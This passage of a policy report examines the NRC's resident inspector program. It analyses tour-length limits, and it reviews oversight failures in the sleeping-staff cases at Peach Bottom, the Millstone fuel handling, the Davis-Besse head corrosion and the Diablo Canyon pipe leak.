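A longer limit means the NRC has to move fewer residents each year. If it has 148 resident posts, the number of residents it had in 2013, and every resident stays for the full tour, a five-year limit forces about 30 moves a year (148 ÷ 5), a seven-year limit about 21, and a ten-year limit about 15.

Each move also brings in a new inspector who has to learn the plant. If that takes 18 months, the middle of the range that residents gave GAO, about 44 of the 148 residents would still be learning at any time under a five-year limit, 32 under a seven-year limit, and 22 under a ten-year limit. Inspectors are still useful while they learn, and a site with two residents can stagger their tours so that one of them always knows the plant.

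But many residents leave before they reach the limit, so the limit forces out fewer people than this suggests. Suppose a fixed share of residents leaves each year, however long they have served. If N is the number of posts, T the limit in years and h the share that leaves early each year, the number of forced moves a year is

N × h ÷ (e^(h × T) − 1)

where e is about 2.718. With 148 posts, a seven-year limit and the 11 percent who left in 1994, this gives 16.3 ÷ 1.16, or about 14. Another 16 residents leave of their own accord, which makes 30 departures in total. The table repeats the calculation for the other limits and for the worst year in Callan's figures.

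| Residents who leave early each year | Five-year limit | Seven-year limit | Ten-year limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 forced moves out of 30 departures | 21 out of 21 | 15 out of 15 |
| 11 percent, as in 1994 | 22 out of 38 | 14 out of 30 | 8 out of 24 |
| 22.3 percent, as in 1997 | 16 out of 49 | 9 out of 42 | 4 out of 37 |

Raising the limit from seven years to ten reduces departures by about five or six a year in every row. That is more than a quarter of the total if nobody leaves early, but only about an eighth at the 1997 rate, when most vacancies had causes other than the limit. Actual vacancies would be higher than the second and third rows show, because Callan did not count residents who moved to another plant and stayed in the program.

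The calculation also assumes that the limit does not affect how many people leave early or apply, though the Commission hopes a longer limit will reduce early departures and attract more applicants. If a family that would turn down a seven-year posting accepts a ten-year one, or a resident with children in high school stays two more years because she no longer has to look for another job, the change could prevent more vacancies than the table shows. Based on the 1997 figures, reducing the share who leave early from 22.3 percent to 15 percent would prevent about eight departures a year under a seven-year limit, compared with about five from extending the limit to ten years.

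## Sleeping staff at Peach Bottom and fuel handling at Millstone

The tour limit guards against inspectors who see something wrong and let it pass, but inspectors can also miss a problem. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, operators slept on duty in the 1980s and guards did so in 2007, and both times the NRC found out only through a tip. At Millstone in Connecticut, NRC staff knew for years how the plant handled its fuel but did not realize that this conflicted with the documents on which its license was based.

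### The night shift in the control room

On March 24, 1987, the NRC's Region I office received information that control room operators were sleeping on duty at Peach Bottom, a Philadelphia Electric plant with two working reactors. The NRC did not name its source in *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), which it sent to every reactor licensee that May.

From March 25 the region kept an inspector in the control room almost continuously. Cowgill (1987), in *Peach Bottom Shift Inspection Watch List*, assigned the shifts to Peach Bottom's own inspectors, regional office staff and inspectors borrowed from the Shoreham plant in New York. The company also heard the allegation within days, and on March 27 its vice president for nuclear operations, Joseph Gallagher, ordered managers to immediately suspend anyone who appeared to be asleep in the control room and recommend their dismissal. His memo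 accompanies Gallo (1987), *Enforcement History*.

The operators now knew about the accusation and the inspectors watching them, so the watch could stop the sleeping but was unlikely to prove that it had happened. According to Stello's *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (1988), NRC investigators separately confirmed the report in the first phase of their inquiry. On March 31, 1987, Victor Stello, by then the NRC's executive director for operations, ordered the company to shut down the plant's one running reactor within 36 hours. The other reactor was already down for refueling.

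The NRC found that for at least five months one or more of the control room staff, including shift supervisors, had periodically slept or neglected their duties, particularly between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. Stello later added that operators had sometimes left the control room area unattended, played video games and read material unrelated to their work. On one occasion a shift superintendent and three of the four reactor operators were dozing at once, according to an NRC official's testimony reported in the Los Angeles Times article *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*.

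The NRC held that managers at every level of the plant knew or should have known about the sleeping. The agency's resident inspectors worked at the same site, but there is no sign that they knew about it.

### What the residents had to go on

The NRC had at least one resident at Peach Bottom by September 1980, more than six years before the shutdown. In February 1988 Thomas Murley, who ran the agency's reactor regulation office, told Maryland's members of Congress that Peach Bottom had three residents, while most two-reactor sites had two. He cited this as an example of the attention the plant had received "over the past few years", but did not say when the third had arrived. The text of his briefing accompanies Gutierrez (1987), *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room*.

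Neither Murley nor the NRC's notice to other plants gave the number of night hours the residents had worked, the figure that would best show whether they had a fair chance of catching the sleepers. At today's minimum of 50 hours of deep backshift inspection a year, a site would receive about 21 hours in five months, or roughly ten two-hour visits. If somebody in the control room was asleep for a fifth of the night and the inspector arrived unexpectedly at random times, the chance of finding a sleeper at least once in ten visits would be about 89 percent. The chance would fall to about 40 percent if somebody was asleep for a twentieth of the night.

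A modest number of night visits should probably have caught a habit as common as the one the NRC described, unless the operators had warning, which they may well have had. A control room holds several people, and any one of them who noticed the door opening could wake the rest. The federal rule that now forbids plant employees to announce an inspector does not prevent this.

On a night shift in June 1985, one inspector found the Unit 3 operator sitting at the control panel with his eyes closed and his head tilted back. The operator denied being asleep and said he was pretending in order to trick the inspector. The NRC called the company in for an enforcement conference but, Gallo recorded, took no enforcement action beyond asking how the company would prevent a repeat. Murley said that "appropriate personnel action" followed.

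Treating a single sighting as one man's lapse was reasonable, but the NRC had other reasons to doubt the operators. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 after a series of errors by four licensed operators, and that month it also reported a complacent attitude toward procedures. It sent a diagnostic team to the plant that summer and held meetings on an improvement program. The NRC evidently knew that the control room staff were careless, but it did not discover that they were sleeping on duty.

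Workers who knew about the sleeping had reasons not to report it. In February 1987, six weeks before the tip, the NRC fined the company $50,000 for dismissing an employee who had engaged in protected activities, a legal term that covers actions such as reporting a safety concern. Relations with inspectors were also poor. A week after the shutdown, the plant's superintendent of operations, D. C. Smith, reminded the control room staff in a memo that some NRC inspectors had met with a lack of cooperation, and asked for courtesy. He added that the "basic problem" was the NRC's perception of a casual attitude toward safety. Workers could have taken the memo to mean that the company still cared more about the NRC's opinion than about the sleeping.

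During the watch, a Peach Bottom operator claimed to have roused a drowsy NRC inspector twice on the night of March 29. According to the NRC Office of Inspector and Auditor's *Investigation of Alleged NRC Inspector Misconduct*, the inspector, one of those from Shoreham, admitted that his eyes had drooped but denied that he had slept. He said he had left to revive himself, as his instructions required. The investigators accepted his account. Door records showed that at least one of the two inspectors on duty had been in the control room for all but 27 minutes of the night.

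The operators were under investigation, so they had a motive to accuse the NRC. Even so, the episode supports a 1977 estimate by Volgenau's staff that an inspector could watch a control room attentively for about four hours, not eight.

A technician also said he had seen two inspectors chatting and laughing with operators for about ten minutes while nobody was at the panels. He could not give names or dates, and the investigators could not confirm his account.

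### Two years of shutdown

In NRC's *Briefing on the Status of Peach Bottom* (1987), Philadelphia Electric's president, John Austin, told the Commissioners that the problems came from poor leadership at the plant, slow training of replacement operators, and a station culture with roots in the years before Three Mile Island. He conceded that senior executives had been slow to see how serious the problems were, although NRC inspectors and the industry's own reviewers had pointed to many of them. The company replaced the plant manager and all the shift superintendents, and put its own monitors in the control room around the clock for several weeks.

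The NRC rejected the first restart plan. Murley objected that the company had not acknowledged its head office's failure to recognize the problems at the plant. The company submitted a revised plan in November 1987 and reorganized in January.

In August 1988 the NRC proposed a record fine of $1.25 million. It also announced fines of $500 to $1,000 for 33 current or former operators, the first civil penalties it had imposed on individual operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. The Commissioners voted 3–0 in April 1989 to let the plant restart, and Unit 2 resumed operation that May. The NRC had promised to inspect around the clock during the restart and to set points beyond which the company could not proceed without permission.

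The lasting changes to the resident program in this period were the N+1 policy, which gave other two-reactor sites three residents, as Peach Bottom already had, and the five-year limit on tours. Neither required residents to be in the control room overnight. Region I's residents objected strongly to the tour limit when Commissioner Kenneth Carr met them in December 1987.

### A letter handed to the residents

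The staff sleeping at Peach Bottom in 2007 were security guards. They worked 12-hour shifts for Wackenhut, a contractor to Exelon, which was by then the licensee. Some watched from fortified towers, while others waited in a "ready room", where they could read or eat but had to be able to respond to an attack.

In late March a former Wackenhut security manager gave the resident inspectors a letter on behalf of guards who were afraid to complain. He asked the NRC not to contact him and not to tell Exelon or Wackenhut about the letter. The NRC Office of the Inspector General later traced how the letter's contents changed as they passed from the residents to the NRC's regional office and then to Exelon.

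| What the letter told the NRC | What Region I told Exelon | What Exelon did |
|---|---|---|
| Guards slept in the towers and elsewhere, and cameras in the towers and staging areas (the ready room) would show it | Guards slept in the towers "and other areas" | Concentrated on the towers and never visited the ready room |
| Guards woke each other to answer radio checks | Nothing | Cited radio checks as evidence that guards stayed awake |
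| Guards feared retaliation and kept quiet when questioned | Guards feared retaliation | Interviewed nine guards, none from the team that was later filmed |

The residents acted promptly, and the region had the letter by March 27, a week after its postmark. A review board met two days later. The Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, complained that there was no sign that the resident or the region had followed up. POGO was wrong about the letter's progress but mostly right about the result, since the follow-up consisted mainly of asking the company whether the charge was true.

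Exelon answered on May 30 that its investigators had found nothing to support the concerns. A regional inspector called to ask how the radio checks worked, and the region closed the case on August 22. Between March and August, a guard filmed his colleagues on four occasions. His video showed ten inattentive guards from one team, on both day and night shifts. According to Lochbaum's *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* (2018), the guard told his supervisors in June, and they ordered him to stop filming.

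On September 10 a reporter from the New York television station WCBS called the NRC and said he had the video. The region held a review board that day and classified the matter as potentially significant, although the reporter had provided less detail than the letter contained. The residents then began making frequent unannounced visits, day and night.

### Why the region did not look

The Inspector General's office found that the region had violated NRC guidance, under which staff should not refer allegations against a company's management to that company. Two of the three concerns the region sent to Exelon were about management. The region began a routine security inspection at the plant on April 30, the date of its letter to Exelon, but the inspectors did not check whether guards were alert. The region also did not ask the residents to watch the guards more closely.

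Regional staff gave several reasons. The letter had no names or dates. Similar complaints in 2005 had not been substantiated, and one engineer asked how many times the NRC should review the same allegations. He also thought the letter contradicted itself, because its author wrote that guards had seen colleagues sleeping in the towers and that the sleepers lay out of sight. According to an internal NRC message, the two statements could not both be true. However, both would be true if a guard went up to wake a colleague and found him on the floor. The letter's author told the Inspector General's office that he could have named guards who would confirm the story, but nobody asked him because he had requested not to be contacted.

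The region's director of reactor projects acknowledged that his staff could have probed Exelon's answer more, but he doubted that this would have changed the outcome. His doubt was reasonable about interviews, since guards from the filmed team denied any knowledge of sleeping even when NRC inspectors questioned them after the video came out. An inspector at the ready room door might also have found everybody awake, because the room was locked and a file cabinet blocked the view into it. But a resident who went to look would have seen the locked door and the cabinet and had good reason to ask about them. An Exelon investigator complained that more detail from the NRC's regional office might have led the company to investigate differently.

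Exelon dismissed Wackenhut that September, the Associated Press reported. The NRC's special inspection team concluded that the inattentive guards had not significantly degraded the plant's security. In February 2008 the NRC issued a White finding but no fine. By then its resident inspectors were making random visits to guard posts at every plant, including on weekends and backshifts, as the agency had told Senator Arlen Specter of Pennsylvania (NRC 2007).

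Lochbaum contrasts this treatment with the 1987 shutdown and argues that the NRC must have been wrong in one of the two cases, because managers tolerated a sustained practice in both. The difference in treatment is easier to defend than he allows. A sleeping operator may miss the start of an accident in a running reactor, while the filmed guards were a reserve force who were allowed to relax. But the 2007 case was worse for the NRC, because its residents had received a written warning months before the broadcast.

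### Emptying the core at Millstone

Every year or two a reactor stops so that workers can replace about a third of its fuel. The used fuel goes into a deep pool, where pumps and heat exchangers carry away its remaining heat. Moving the whole core into the pool and returning the reusable fuel afterwards can make the outage simpler and shorter than moving only the fuel being replaced. Northeast Utilities routinely moved the whole core at Millstone Unit 1. The unit's safety analysis report, the licensee's description of the plant to the NRC, which supports the license, treated moving a third of the core as normal and moving all of it as exceptional.

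George Galatis, a senior engineer at the company, noticed the discrepancy in 1992. He worried that the cooling system might partly fail while the pool held a full core, and that the pool would then overheat. Time magazine told his story in March 1996 and reported that crews had sometimes started moving fuel 65 hours after shutdown, instead of waiting 250 as they should have. By a standard approximation, the fuel gives off about one and a half times as much heat at 65 hours as at 250.

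Galatis pressed the issue inside the company for many months. In August 1995 he and an advocacy group, We the People, petitioned the NRC to suspend the unit's license. Northeast Utilities maintained that the practice was safe and had already asked for a license amendment to permit it. The NRC granted the amendment that November, so it evidently accepted that the plant could empty the core safely under the right conditions, but the company had failed to obtain that judgment before adopting the practice.

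In December 1995 the Inspector General's office reported that NRC staff, including inspectors, had known for years that workers emptied Unit 1's core during outages but had not recognized that this departed from the plant's licensing documents. The work takes days and is among the most conspicuous jobs of an outage, but the staff had not compared it with the safety analysis report.

In response, the NRC told inspectors to check the relevant parts of that report against what they saw at the plant. In October 1996 it also required licensees nationwide to explain how they knew that their plants matched their design documents. By then all three Millstone reactors were shut, and the company's problems had turned out to go far beyond the fuel pool. The NRC proposed a $2.1 million fine in December 1997, and Unit 1 never restarted.

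### Insiders and residents

The warnings in these cases came from current or former workers for the company or its contractor: the former security manager, the guard with the camera, Galatis and, probably, the unnamed source of 1987. This does not show that residents rarely catch such problems. When a resident finds a dozing guard and the company corrects it, the incident may get only a line in an inspection report that few people read, so the famous cases are disproportionately those that needed a whistleblower.

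The cases show that insiders can supply information that inspectors cannot easily get. A guard in the ready room sees how his colleagues behave when no supervisor is there, and an engineer such as Galatis has the time and training to compare a refueling plan with a long technical document. Insiders can complain in person to the residents, who are nearby and do not work for the company. The security manager sent his letter to them. But NRC rules require residents to forward complaints to the regional office, and at Peach Bottom the residents played no further part until the television station called.

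Workers who report problems also take a larger risk than inspectors do. The guard who made the video was suspended that September over what Lochbaum calls "trustworthiness concerns". In October 1996 the NRC ordered Northeast Utilities to have outsiders oversee how Millstone treated employees who raised concerns.

### What a change of inspector could have done

Rotation would not have helped the residents see the sleeping at Peach Bottom. A new inspector keeping the same hours would also have been absent at 3 a.m., and a long-serving resident whom workers trusted might have heard rumors that a newcomer would not. More unannounced night visits would have been the direct remedy. The campaign group Three Mile Island Alert makes one claim that would support rotation. Its chronology of the plant claims that the NRC knew of a cot near the control room before the cot was removed in spring 1988. If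 that is true, somebody saw a sign of sleeping and let it pass, but the claim is unconfirmed and the reactors were already shut down.

A new inspector is more useful against a practice that is visible but has come to seem normal. Millstone looks like such a case, yet rotation did not solve the problem there. Under the 1988 limit, any resident posted there that year should normally have left by 1993, but their successors saw the same refueling practice and did not object either. Many other plants also emptied their cores routinely, so an inspector arriving from one of them would have found nothing odd. Rotation can expose a habit peculiar to one plant, but not one common across the industry, and it does not help when neither the old inspector nor the new one has read the license closely.

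Rotating inspectors could plausibly have helped only if friendship or long habit had kept one quiet, and none of the three investigations found that it had. The clearest sign of habit appeared in the regional office, where the time limit on resident inspectors' assignments does not apply. The engineer who reviewed the 2007 letter admitted that he may have taken it less seriously because he knew its author had raised unsubstantiated complaints before. The branch chief who accepted Exelon's reply had once been a resident inspector at another Exelon plant, and he told the Inspector General's office that he knew the company's procedures had worked there.

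## Corrosion found late at Davis-Besse and Diablo Canyon

Workers and former workers supplied most of the warnings at Peach Bottom and Millstone. At Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with one pressurized water reactor, the warnings were clogged filters, dirty cooling coils and a rust-colored crust on the reactor. The resident inspectors knew about most of these signs by the spring of 2000, but the company didn't find the corrosion damage until March 2002, partly by luck. In 2020 a pipe at Diablo Canyon in California rusted through beneath its insulation, and the NRC's Inspector General and the agency's staff disagreed about whether the residents should have noticed.

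### How acid ate through a reactor's lid

The head of a pressurized water reactor is a domed steel lid bolted to the top of the vessel that holds the fuel. Control rods, which slow the nuclear reaction, pass through the head inside tubes called nozzles. A Babcock & Wilcox reactor like Davis-Besse's has about 69 nozzles, made of a nickel alloy that resists ordinary corrosion but can crack after years in hot, pressurized water. The head at Davis-Besse was 6.63 inches thick and made of carbon steel, which corrodes, so it had a thin stainless steel lining on the inside.

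The cooling water contains boric acid because boron absorbs neutrons, which helps control the reaction. When the water leaks through a crack, it turns to steam and leaves the acid behind. Dry boric acid crystals barely affect steel, but a concentrated solution dissolves it. In tests that imitated leaking nozzles, steel corroded at about 4 inches a year, fast enough to go through the head in 20 months. Davis-Besse ran for two years between refuelings, and a leak that caused this much corrosion could be too small for the plant's instruments to measure.

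In February 2002 the licensee, FirstEnergy, shut the reactor down to refuel it and check the nozzles for cracks. It found a long crack in nozzle 3, and contractors machined away the damaged part. As they withdrew the machine, the nozzle tipped sideways, although more than six inches of steel should have held it upright. On March 5 the company found a cavity beside the nozzle that covered 20 to 30 square inches and reached down to the lining. There, the lining alone had been holding in water at about 2,150 pounds per square inch, which its designers never meant it to do. If it had burst, cooling water would have escaped through the hole, and the emergency pumps would have had to keep the fuel covered.

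The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (September 2002) is the most detailed account of how the agency missed the damage. The task force concluded that the damage was preventable and blamed the NRC itself, as well as the company and the industry.

### Six years of signs

Davis-Besse had a long history of leaks from the flanges, the bolted joints that connect the nozzles to the control rod machinery above the head. Acid from these joints dripped onto the head, so the company had a ready explanation for any deposits there. It also knew of other leaks inside the containment building. The evidence came from inspections of the head during refueling, from the coolers that keep the building's air at a safe temperature, and from the monitors that draw air through filters to detect radioactive leaks.

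| When | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Rust-stained acid deposits on the head, with no flange leaking | The company blamed old flange leaks |
| Spring 1998 | More deposits, some brown, with only minor flange leakage | The company blamed old flange leaks again |
| October 1998 | Acid had destroyed one nut on a valve and 93 percent of another | The NRC cited the company, which revised its program for controlling acid corrosion |
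| November 1998 to May 1999 | Acid coated the air coolers | Workers cleaned them 17 times; the company mainly blamed leaking safety valves |
| Late 1998 onward | Monitor filters that normally lasted a month clogged, at times within a day | Workers changed the filters more often |
| May 1999 | Reddish-brown dust appeared on the filters | A laboratory identified iron oxide, probably from a very small steam leak; the company installed portable air cleaners |
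| April 2000 | About 15 gallons of red-brown deposits had flowed from openings around the head | Workers cleaned part of the head and restarted the reactor |
| May 1999 to February 2002 | Acid kept coating the coolers | Workers cleaned them 11 more times |

The best clue was the boric acid and rust collecting on the filters. In October 1998 the company had altered the pipes from its safety valves, so any leakage from them escaped into the building. That explained some of the acid, although steam from those valves carries much less boric acid than water from the rest of the system. In May 1999 the company restored the pipes, checked the flanges and found none leaking. Unexplained leakage fell, but only to three to five times its earlier average, so something else was leaking. The continuing rust on the filters meant that steel was corroding somewhere in the building.

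The rust alone did not show that the head was corroding, because some of it could have come from the corroded gratings, pipes and cable trays that the task force found elsewhere in the building. But together with the brown deposits on the head at three refuelings in a row, it was a good reason to clean the head completely and look at the metal.

After the valve incident, the company trained staff to recognize red or brown boric acid deposits as a sign of corroding steel, and included a question about it on the test. In May 2001, a Davis-Besse engineer told an industry workshop what the plant had learned and ended with a slide reading "May your boric acid always be white!" At the time, the cavity was growing under brown boric acid at the same plant. Some of the people who cleaned the reactor head in 2000 had missed the training, and some who took it had not understood it.

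Schedule pressure also contributed. In 2000 the company removed its cleaning equipment after one day, without consulting the engineer in charge of the job, and put the head back on the reactor as planned. Deposits remained around the central nozzles. A staff newsletter announced the next day that workers had successfully cleaned the head, and the company's quality auditors praised the work without looking at the head or the videotapes. The number of engineers at the plant fell from 218 in 1991 to 123 in 2001.

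### What the residents knew

The residents knew about the leakage, the coolers and the filters. The resident office discussed the leakage in five consecutive inspection reports between February and September 1999. The last report noted that nobody had found the source of the rust and that the company planned a thorough search at the next refueling. The company then carried out only routine inspections, and the NRC task force found no record that the agency had checked.

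In April 2000 the senior resident learned that the company had found boric acid on the head. He did not investigate or tell his supervisor. He told the task force that he remembered white crystals and had considered the boric acid unimportant. He said he had expected the company to deal with it properly because he had reviewed its corrosion program favorably the year before.

His memory of white crystals is hard to reconcile with the records. One of the company's reports described the deposits as red-brown and had photographs attached. Another mentioned only an accumulation of boron and attributed it to the flanges. He was not sure which he had read. GAO (2004), in its review of the case, printed a photograph of rust and boric acid on the head, captioned as what the resident inspector had been shown during the 2000 refueling. If the caption is right, he saw the evidence and did not recognize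 it.

None of the inspectors the task force interviewed had been trained in boric acid corrosion or in the cracking of this nickel alloy. Visiting specialists missed the corrosion too. An inspector from the regional office watched tests on the head in April 2000, the same week the company filmed the deposits. He also reviewed a company report that boric acid was hiding the head's bolts, and judged the company's response appropriate. He recalled nothing unusual. In 1999 another inspector watched a crew clean the air coolers, but he was there to check the crew's protection from radiation and did not ask why the coolers needed cleaning so often. Specialists can help only if they are looking at the right thing, and the same will be true of residents when the NRC begins giving them some of this work in 2026.

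### A short-staffed office at a well-regarded plant

From November 1998 to October 1999, when problems with the coolers and filters were worst, Davis-Besse had one resident inspector instead of two. The senior resident had moved to another site, and the region did not get its first choice to replace him. The NRC eventually promoted the remaining resident, which left his old post empty. That inspector was also the only one assigned to the special inspection of the corroded valve, and he had to support the enforcement case that followed.

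The NRC spent 1,422 inspection hours at Davis-Besse in 1999, compared with an average of 2,558 at the region's single-reactor sites. Both the senior resident and the junior resident who arrived later came to the plant before qualifying as reactor inspectors. Unqualified residents can inspect only some areas, and the senior resident has to spend time training them.

The regional office was also short of people. A senior engineer's post in the branch that supervised the plant was vacant for most of the year ending in June 1998 and again from September 1999 to May 2000, including during both refuelings. During the first vacancy, the branch chief was also responsible for Clinton, an Illinois plant in a long shutdown over safety problems. Two other plants in the region, D.C. Cook and LaSalle, were also in long shutdowns over safety problems. The regional office therefore sent its people where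 it thought they were most needed, and it regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer.

This was a sensible way to ration inspectors, but a plant with a good record received fewer hours and less discussion at the region's performance meetings, so the NRC had fewer chances to discover that the record was wrong. No senior regional manager visited the plant in 1998. The branch chief heard about the leaks. He mentioned the coolers and filters in his logbook many times over about three years, and he said he normally raised such matters at the region's daily meeting. Most of the senior managers did not remember hearing about them.

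### Decisions away from the plant

The NRC's inspection program gave the residents little help in connecting the signs of corrosion. Inspections of how well the company fixed its problems were due about every two years, but two and a half years passed between the 1998 and 2001 inspections. The February 2001 team chose its cases from a list of one-line summaries. The report of red-brown deposits was listed only as boric acid leaking from openings near the head, with no mention of color or quantity, and the team did not choose it. Nobody from the NRC's regional office suggested looking at the leakage.

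The NRC had an optional procedure for inspecting a company's defenses against boric acid, but in ten years inspectors had used it at only 15 reactors. The inspector who examined the corroded valve did not use it. The agency canceled the procedure for lack of use in September 2001, six months before the company found the cavity.

The Reactor Oversight Process began during the April 2000 refueling and took some of the residents' attention. One resident believed that the new program did not cover the clogged filters or the condition of the head, but the task force thought he was mistaken. The program's performance indicator for leakage would register a problem only above 0.5 gallons a minute, half the permitted rate. The 1999 peak of 0.8 gallons would have triggered an extra inspection if the indicator had existed then. By the time it did, leakage had fallen to between 0.1 and 0.3 gallons a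 minute, so the indicator remained Green.

Headquarters made matters worse in November 1999 by relaxing a license rule at the company's request. The rule had required the plant to begin shutting down within six hours if both sets of radiation monitors were out of service, which had happened at least twice. The headquarters project manager knew about the dirty coolers but, unlike the residents, did not know about the filters. Project managers were supposed to serve at least three years, but Davis-Besse had nine between 1990 and 2001. Guidance also called for them to visit every quarter, but none of the three who served from 1999 had done so until shortly before the task force's review.

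The last decision concerned cracks in the nozzles. In 2001 inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around several nozzles that could make a nozzle break off. The NRC asked the plants most at risk to check their nozzles by December 31. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until Davis-Besse's spring refueling. By the end of November inspections had found cracked nozzles at every other Babcock & Wilcox reactor, and the NRC staff prepared an order to close Davis-Besse. They dropped it when the company agreed to shut down by February 16, 2002, and to run the head at a lower temperature until then.

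Headquarters staff weighed the risk that a nozzle would break, but did not consider that a leak might be corroding the head. The company had told them that deposits would hide some nozzles from view. It did not tell them that the deposits were thick and red-brown, or show them the videotapes. The resident office already knew of unexplained rust and of deposits on the head. Knowing about both might have made headquarters less willing to wait.

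In December 2002 the NRC's Inspector General reported that staff had allowed the delay largely because they worried about the cost of a shutdown to FirstEnergy, according to the trade magazine ENR. NRC chairman Richard Meserve sharply criticized the report. The dispute matters for the agency's independence. The delay had little effect on the cavity, which had been forming for years, but it added 47 days in which the lining might have failed.

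### Fifty-one recommendations

The first team the NRC sent to investigate, in March 2002, included one of the plant's resident inspectors (NRC, 2002). He knew the plant, but he was also helping to examine events that his own office had overseen. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the team found that signs of corrosion had existed since at least 1998 and that the company had missed several chances to spot them. The task force examined what the NRC itself had missed.

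The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers accepted all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* page. Several concerned residents directly. It wanted the NRC to:

- train inspectors in boric acid corrosion and the cracking of nickel alloys, and in keeping a questioning attitude
- give residents clearer instructions on pursuing problems they notice in their daily reviews, and on following up those that never become findings
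- set levels of unexplained leakage at which inspectors would press the company harder
- set minimum staffing levels for resident offices and measure whether it met them
- remind regional managers to visit plants

The recommendation on leakage would probably have made the most difference at Davis-Besse. For nearly three years the plant's leak rate was at or above 0.1 gallons a minute, the level that now calls for closer attention from resident inspectors.

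The Inspector General's office also investigated the April 2000 refueling, and the NRC (2003) released its inquiry in October. Samuel Collins (2004), in *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S*, replied for the staff that the agency's programs needed improvement. The Inspector General, Hubert Bell (2004), in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*, took the staff's reply as an acknowledgment of an "institutional failure". That description is fairer than blaming the senior resident, because his supervisor, the specialists and headquarters all had parts of the same evidence.

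In the title of its May 2004 review, GAO called on the NRC to resolve the issues from Davis-Besse "more aggressively and comprehensively". The NRC (2004) had complained that the draft did not give a balanced picture of its actions.

### More hours, better training or a follow-up visit

The 1999 vacancy makes a shortage of inspection hours look more important than it was. Inspectors could see the head only when the reactor was shut down, and by the refueling of April 2000 the NRC had filled both resident posts. The senior resident had heard about the deposits but needed the time and the inclination to go and look at them. The two residents entered the containment building seven times between them during that refueling. At three other sites the task force checked, the number ranged from four or five in a year to 16 in a single refueling, so Davis-Besse was not unusual. A second resident in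 1999 might still have pressed harder about the filters, since the only inspector there was busy with the valve case.

Training would have made the senior resident more likely to recognize the red-brown deposits as a danger, but not certain to, because trained company engineers missed the same sign.

The best remedy was for the NRC to follow up on what it already knew. The task force identified three facts an inspector needed to connect: the leakage had continued for years despite the company's searches, steel was corroding somewhere, and the flanges could not account for the deposits on the head. The residents knew most or all of this by April 2000. These facts are easier to connect after someone has found the hole, and the residents were also screening thousands of company reports a year. But the company had promised to find the source of the rust at that refueling, and an inspector who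 asked for the results would have learned that there were none.

### A rusted pipe at Diablo Canyon

On July 17, 2020, Pacific Gas and Electric shut down Diablo Canyon's Unit 2 because hydrogen was leaking from its generator. The auxiliary feedwater system, idle until then, began supplying the four steam generators. Six days later the company found that a pipe in the auxiliary system was leaking 3.9 gallons a minute, about 1 percent of the system's flow. Damaged insulation had let moisture through the pipe's aluminum jacket, and the steel had rusted through from the outside.

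The company closed off the leaking pipe while the system continued to supply other steam generators. It repaired the damage and had the reactor back at full power by August 3. The NRC issued a Green finding because the company had not acted on the industry's experience with corrosion under insulation. The consequences were far milder than at Davis-Besse, but in both cases corrosion had weakened a part with no moving pieces, which tests of pumps and valves can easily miss.

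The NRC Office of the Inspector General opened an inquiry, case 20-025, after receiving allegations that the agency had not properly inspected the auxiliary feedwater system. The dispute centered on an April 2020 inspection in which the residents reported completing a full walkdown of the system at both reactors. The NRC staff's *Assessment of the Office of Inspector General Event Inquiry* quotes the findings and disputes them.

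| Inspector General's office | NRC staff |
|---|---|
| Inspectors failed to notice rain-soaked insulation that had been in poor condition for a long time | Superficial damage to a pipe's jacket is common and does not show that the pipe is corroded |
| Inspectors reported a complete walkdown but never entered the area of the Unit 2 leak during it | They had visited the area in January, February and March, and did so again in June and July |
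| They spent about five hours on direct inspection of two reactors' systems | They spent 9.5 hours, five of them near the equipment; the NRC's estimate for the job is 12 |
| Senior officials admitted that the inspection fell short of their expectations | The inquiry took the officials' remarks out of context |

The staff corrected some errors in the inquiry, such as its claim that feedwater system problems forced the shutdown, when the cause was the generator. But they confirmed the most important fact, that no inspector entered the area during the April inspection. They argued that the inspectors had met the procedure's aims by reviewing records, examining other parts of the system and visiting the area in other months. The procedure requires inspectors to "walkdown and verify" that the system is correctly aligned and able to work. The staff conceded that this implies a physical walk, and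 that people in the agency disagreed about how extensive the walk had to be.

They also argued that the inspectors could do little about a damaged jacket. Inspectors may not remove insulation. Under NRC guidance, a safety system is presumed able to work until there is evidence otherwise, so the inspectors would have needed signs that the pipe was wet and badly corroded to make the company act at once. The company had access to an industry database with reports of similar corrosion, but the residents did not. The NRC recommended that companies remove some insulation to check for rust, but only at plants more than 40 years old, and Diablo Canyon was younger.

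This shows that the residents could not have compelled the company to look, but they may still have been able to ask. In December 1998, a few months before the rust appeared on Davis-Besse's filters, an NRC inspector there questioned the company's plans for a leaking valve because they did not include checking under its insulation. He had no proof of a second leak, but a few weeks earlier he had seen what acid did to another valve, and he thought the company should check. The company removed the insulation and found a second leak, running three-quarters of the way around a joint.

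Reduced visits during the pandemic are a weak explanation for the late discovery of corrosion at Diablo Canyon. The Inspector General's office said the insulation had long been in poor condition. If so, the residents had been passing it about once a month before the pandemic began. They also partially inspected the auxiliary feedwater system about twice a year from 2015 to 2020. That system and the emergency diesel generators accounted for half of the 12 partial inspections the site needed each year. The Inspector General's office criticized this concentration, but both systems were among the most important equipment for safety. Partial inspections mainly check whether pumps, valves and switches are ready to work, so the area of the leak, which had mostly pipes and four valves, was a low priority.

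Training would therefore have helped more than extra hours. An inspector who knew that water trapped behind a dented jacket can rust a pipe from the outside would have had a reason to stop there. The staff recommended such training, although they said the inspectors could not reasonably have found the corrosion. They also planned to reconsider the wording of the walkdown procedure. The Davis-Besse task force had already told the NRC that it put too little emphasis on inspecting passive parts.

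### Inspecting from home

The NRC sent most of its employees home on March 16, 2020. Three days later it told resident inspectors to visit their plants once every three workdays, and on April 6 it issued a formal memorandum. Further guidance encouraged inspectors to do as much of each procedure as they could remotely and go to the plant only for the rest. Part of a full walkdown still had to take place on site, but the guidance the staff quoted did not specify how much.

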